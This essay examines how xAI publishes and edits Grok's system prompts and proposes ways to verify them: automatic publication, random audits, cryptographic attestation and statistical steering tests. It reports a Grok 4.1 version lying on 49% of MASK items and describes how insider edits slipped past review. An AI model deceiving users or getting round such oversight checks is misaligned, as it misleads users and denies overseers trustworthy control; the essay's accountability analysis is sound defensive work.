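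xAI did publish one important prompt elsewhere. Its coding tool, Grok Build, had been uploading users' entire folders to the company's cloud storage, and one user reported losing control of passwords, photos and private keys. In July 2026, within about a day of the outcry, xAI released the tool's whole codebase, with its main system prompt inside. Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, presumed that the aim was to regain users' trust. The sequence resembles that of May 2025, when xAI also opened its files just after a scandal. The tool's prompt reveals nothing about the bot on X, however.

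xAI's safety documents are no substitute for the published prompts. The company released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A month later, its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) said that, for transparency, it "may publish" information about its adherence to the framework, benchmark results, how much of its code its models write, and surveys of employees. That list does not include prompts, although the framework counts them among the safeguards.

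The omission matters because one version of Grok 4.1 only narrowly passed xAI's honesty test. xAI's framework allows it to deploy a model only if the model lies on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before answering, so about ten more lies on the 1,000-question test would have put it at the limit. xAI ran the test with its "production system prompt", which the card does not include. xAI also uses the system prompt to tell Grok not to deceive users. If an insider reworded that one instruction after the test, the live product could in principle exceed xAI's limit while the card still showed a pass.

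### What a published prompt can prove

A published prompt is a company's statement about what it runs, and a reader of the GitHub page can't tell whether it is accurate, out of date, incomplete or false.

Extracting the system prompt from Grok can reveal omissions in the version on GitHub but can't rule them out. If many users independently extract a sentence that is missing from GitHub, something is wrong with the published version. If their extractions match it, Grok received at least that text in those conversations on that day, but it may also have received instructions that the extractions missed. An extra instruction might apply only to certain users or subjects, or might require the model to keep it secret.

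Even a complete prompt does not show the search results Grok receives, how the model was trained, or how its search ranks posts. If xAI was right that the prompt had not changed when Grok's answers about Musk softened in April 2025, an accurate repository would have shown no change at that time.

Publishing the prompts would have been much more useful against the February edit than against the May one. The February edit apparently passed through xAI's normal release process. If that process had included posting every change, anyone could have found the sentence telling Grok to ignore sources about Musk and Trump on GitHub, and that prospect might have made the employee or the reviewers reconsider. The May edit bypassed the process. Someone who skips review would not post the new wording on GitHub, so a repository that staff update by hand would still have shown the old prompt while Grok wrote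 about South Africa.

Publishing the prompts makes xAI somewhat accountable, even without proof that Grok uses them. If the company posted a false prompt, it would be making a specific public claim that a former employee or a court could later expose as false. xAI could alter the repository's history, but other users had made 500 copies by September 2026, and comparing them with the original would reveal any discrepancy.

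### Closing the gap

Automatic publication is the easiest improvement. The system that delivers a new prompt to the live servers would also post it to GitHub within seconds. The published text would have to include everything that xAI's software adds to Grok's input, as would an internal comparison of running and approved text. The system should copy the text from the live servers, because the approved files would not include an edit that somebody made directly on those servers.

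Publishing prompt changes immediately would mean giving up some secrecy. If users discovered a phrase that made Grok explain how to build a weapon, and xAI added a temporary line to block it, publishing that line at once would reveal the weakness. xAI could instead immediately publish a hash of the new text combined with a random number, which would stop people from guessing short passages, and release the text and the number a month later. Anyone could then check the text against the hash, so xAI could keep the line secret for that month but couldn't alter it afterwards without being noticed.

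An outside auditor with permission to read the live settings at random times could compare them with GitHub to check whether xAI is really using the published text. If an edit lasted eight hours, as the one in May roughly did, three random checks a day would have a 70% chance of catching it, and ten would have about a 98% chance. Comparing the texts is easy, but it is harder to give an outsider access to a live system, which creates one more insider, and to make sure that xAI can't choose what the auditor sees.

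xAI already accepts some scrutiny of this kind. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an independent accounting firm tests over several months whether a company's security controls work. It also names insiders among the threats that its security plan must address and promises to limit access to what each job requires. But those passages are mainly about the theft of model weights and the protection of users' data. Adding prompts to such an audit would be a modest extension.

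Cryptographic attestation would reduce the need to trust either xAI or an auditor. Some processors can hash the software they have loaded and sign the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. xAI would publish the program that assembles Grok's input and the prompt template. Anyone could then hash those files and compare the result with the hash the chip signed.

This would be much harder than it sounds, because someone who reads a reply on X has no connection to the server that wrote it. xAI would need to attach a signed receipt to each post. The signed program would also have to contain every route by which instructions can arrive. If it fetched an analysis from a second model, as Colin Fraser suspected in May, an insider could change the second model's instructions without changing the hash. xAI would have to disclose code it now keeps private, and everyone would have to trust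 the chipmaker. The expense may be difficult to justify for a bot that answers questions about baseball salaries, but it is easier to justify for Grok because users have asked it hundreds of thousands of times to check other people's posts.

Outsiders can also test Grok's answers without xAI's help. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a statistical test to detect ideological steering. The tester collects answers to the same questions at two different times and calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference between the two sets. If that probability falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, the test reports a change. At a 5% threshold, a daily test on one subject would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if xAI changed nothing. At 0.1%, it would raise one in just under three years but miss more of the subtle edits. Even a genuine alarm shows only that the answers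 changed, possibly because of a new prompt, a retrained model or different search results.

Here is how each method would probably have fared with the 2025 failures, if it had been in place at the time:

| Method | February line about Musk and Trump | May edit about South Africa | Retired lines of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by hand | Visible only if staff posted the search directions | Not visible | Not visible |
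| Automatic publication of the prompt file | Probably missed, because the line came with the search results | Visible, if taken from the live servers | Probably missed |
| Automatic publication of everything the software adds | Visible | Visible, if taken from the live servers | Visible |
| Random checks by an auditor | Mismatch likely if xAI had not posted the line | Depends on the number of checks | Depends on the number of checks |
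| Attestation of the whole input program | Visible as a changed hash | Visible as a changed hash | Visible as a changed hash |
| Statistical tests of answers | Detected only with questions about misinformation | Probably detected | Probably detected |

An outsider can tell from a hash that the text has changed, but someone has to read the text to judge whether the change is good. Attestation would therefore work best alongside publication.

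### Measure 7.1 of the European code

The European Union asks AI companies to report their system prompts to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the report must specify how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt.

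xAI's framework of June 2026 borrows the chapter's vocabulary and describes its own analysis of risks as "following" it. That is what one would expect from a signatory, although a company can follow a code without having signed it. In the framework, xAI again lists system prompts as a safeguard. It makes no commitment to publish them.

A Model Report would have one advantage over the GitHub repository, because a company risks more by misleading a regulator than by letting a web page go out of date, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions. But the report would come too early to cover edits like those made in 2025. It describes a model at release, and the February and May edits changed products that were already live. It also concerns the model, while one Grok model can run under separate prompts in the app, on X and in a dozen personas.

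xAI's conditions for reconsidering its evaluations also don't cover ordinary prompt edits. Its framework mentions the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a new use that materially increases the risk, and evidence that an earlier judgment no longer holds. An employee could replace Grok's instructions the day after the AI Office received an accurate copy, which would then be out of date.
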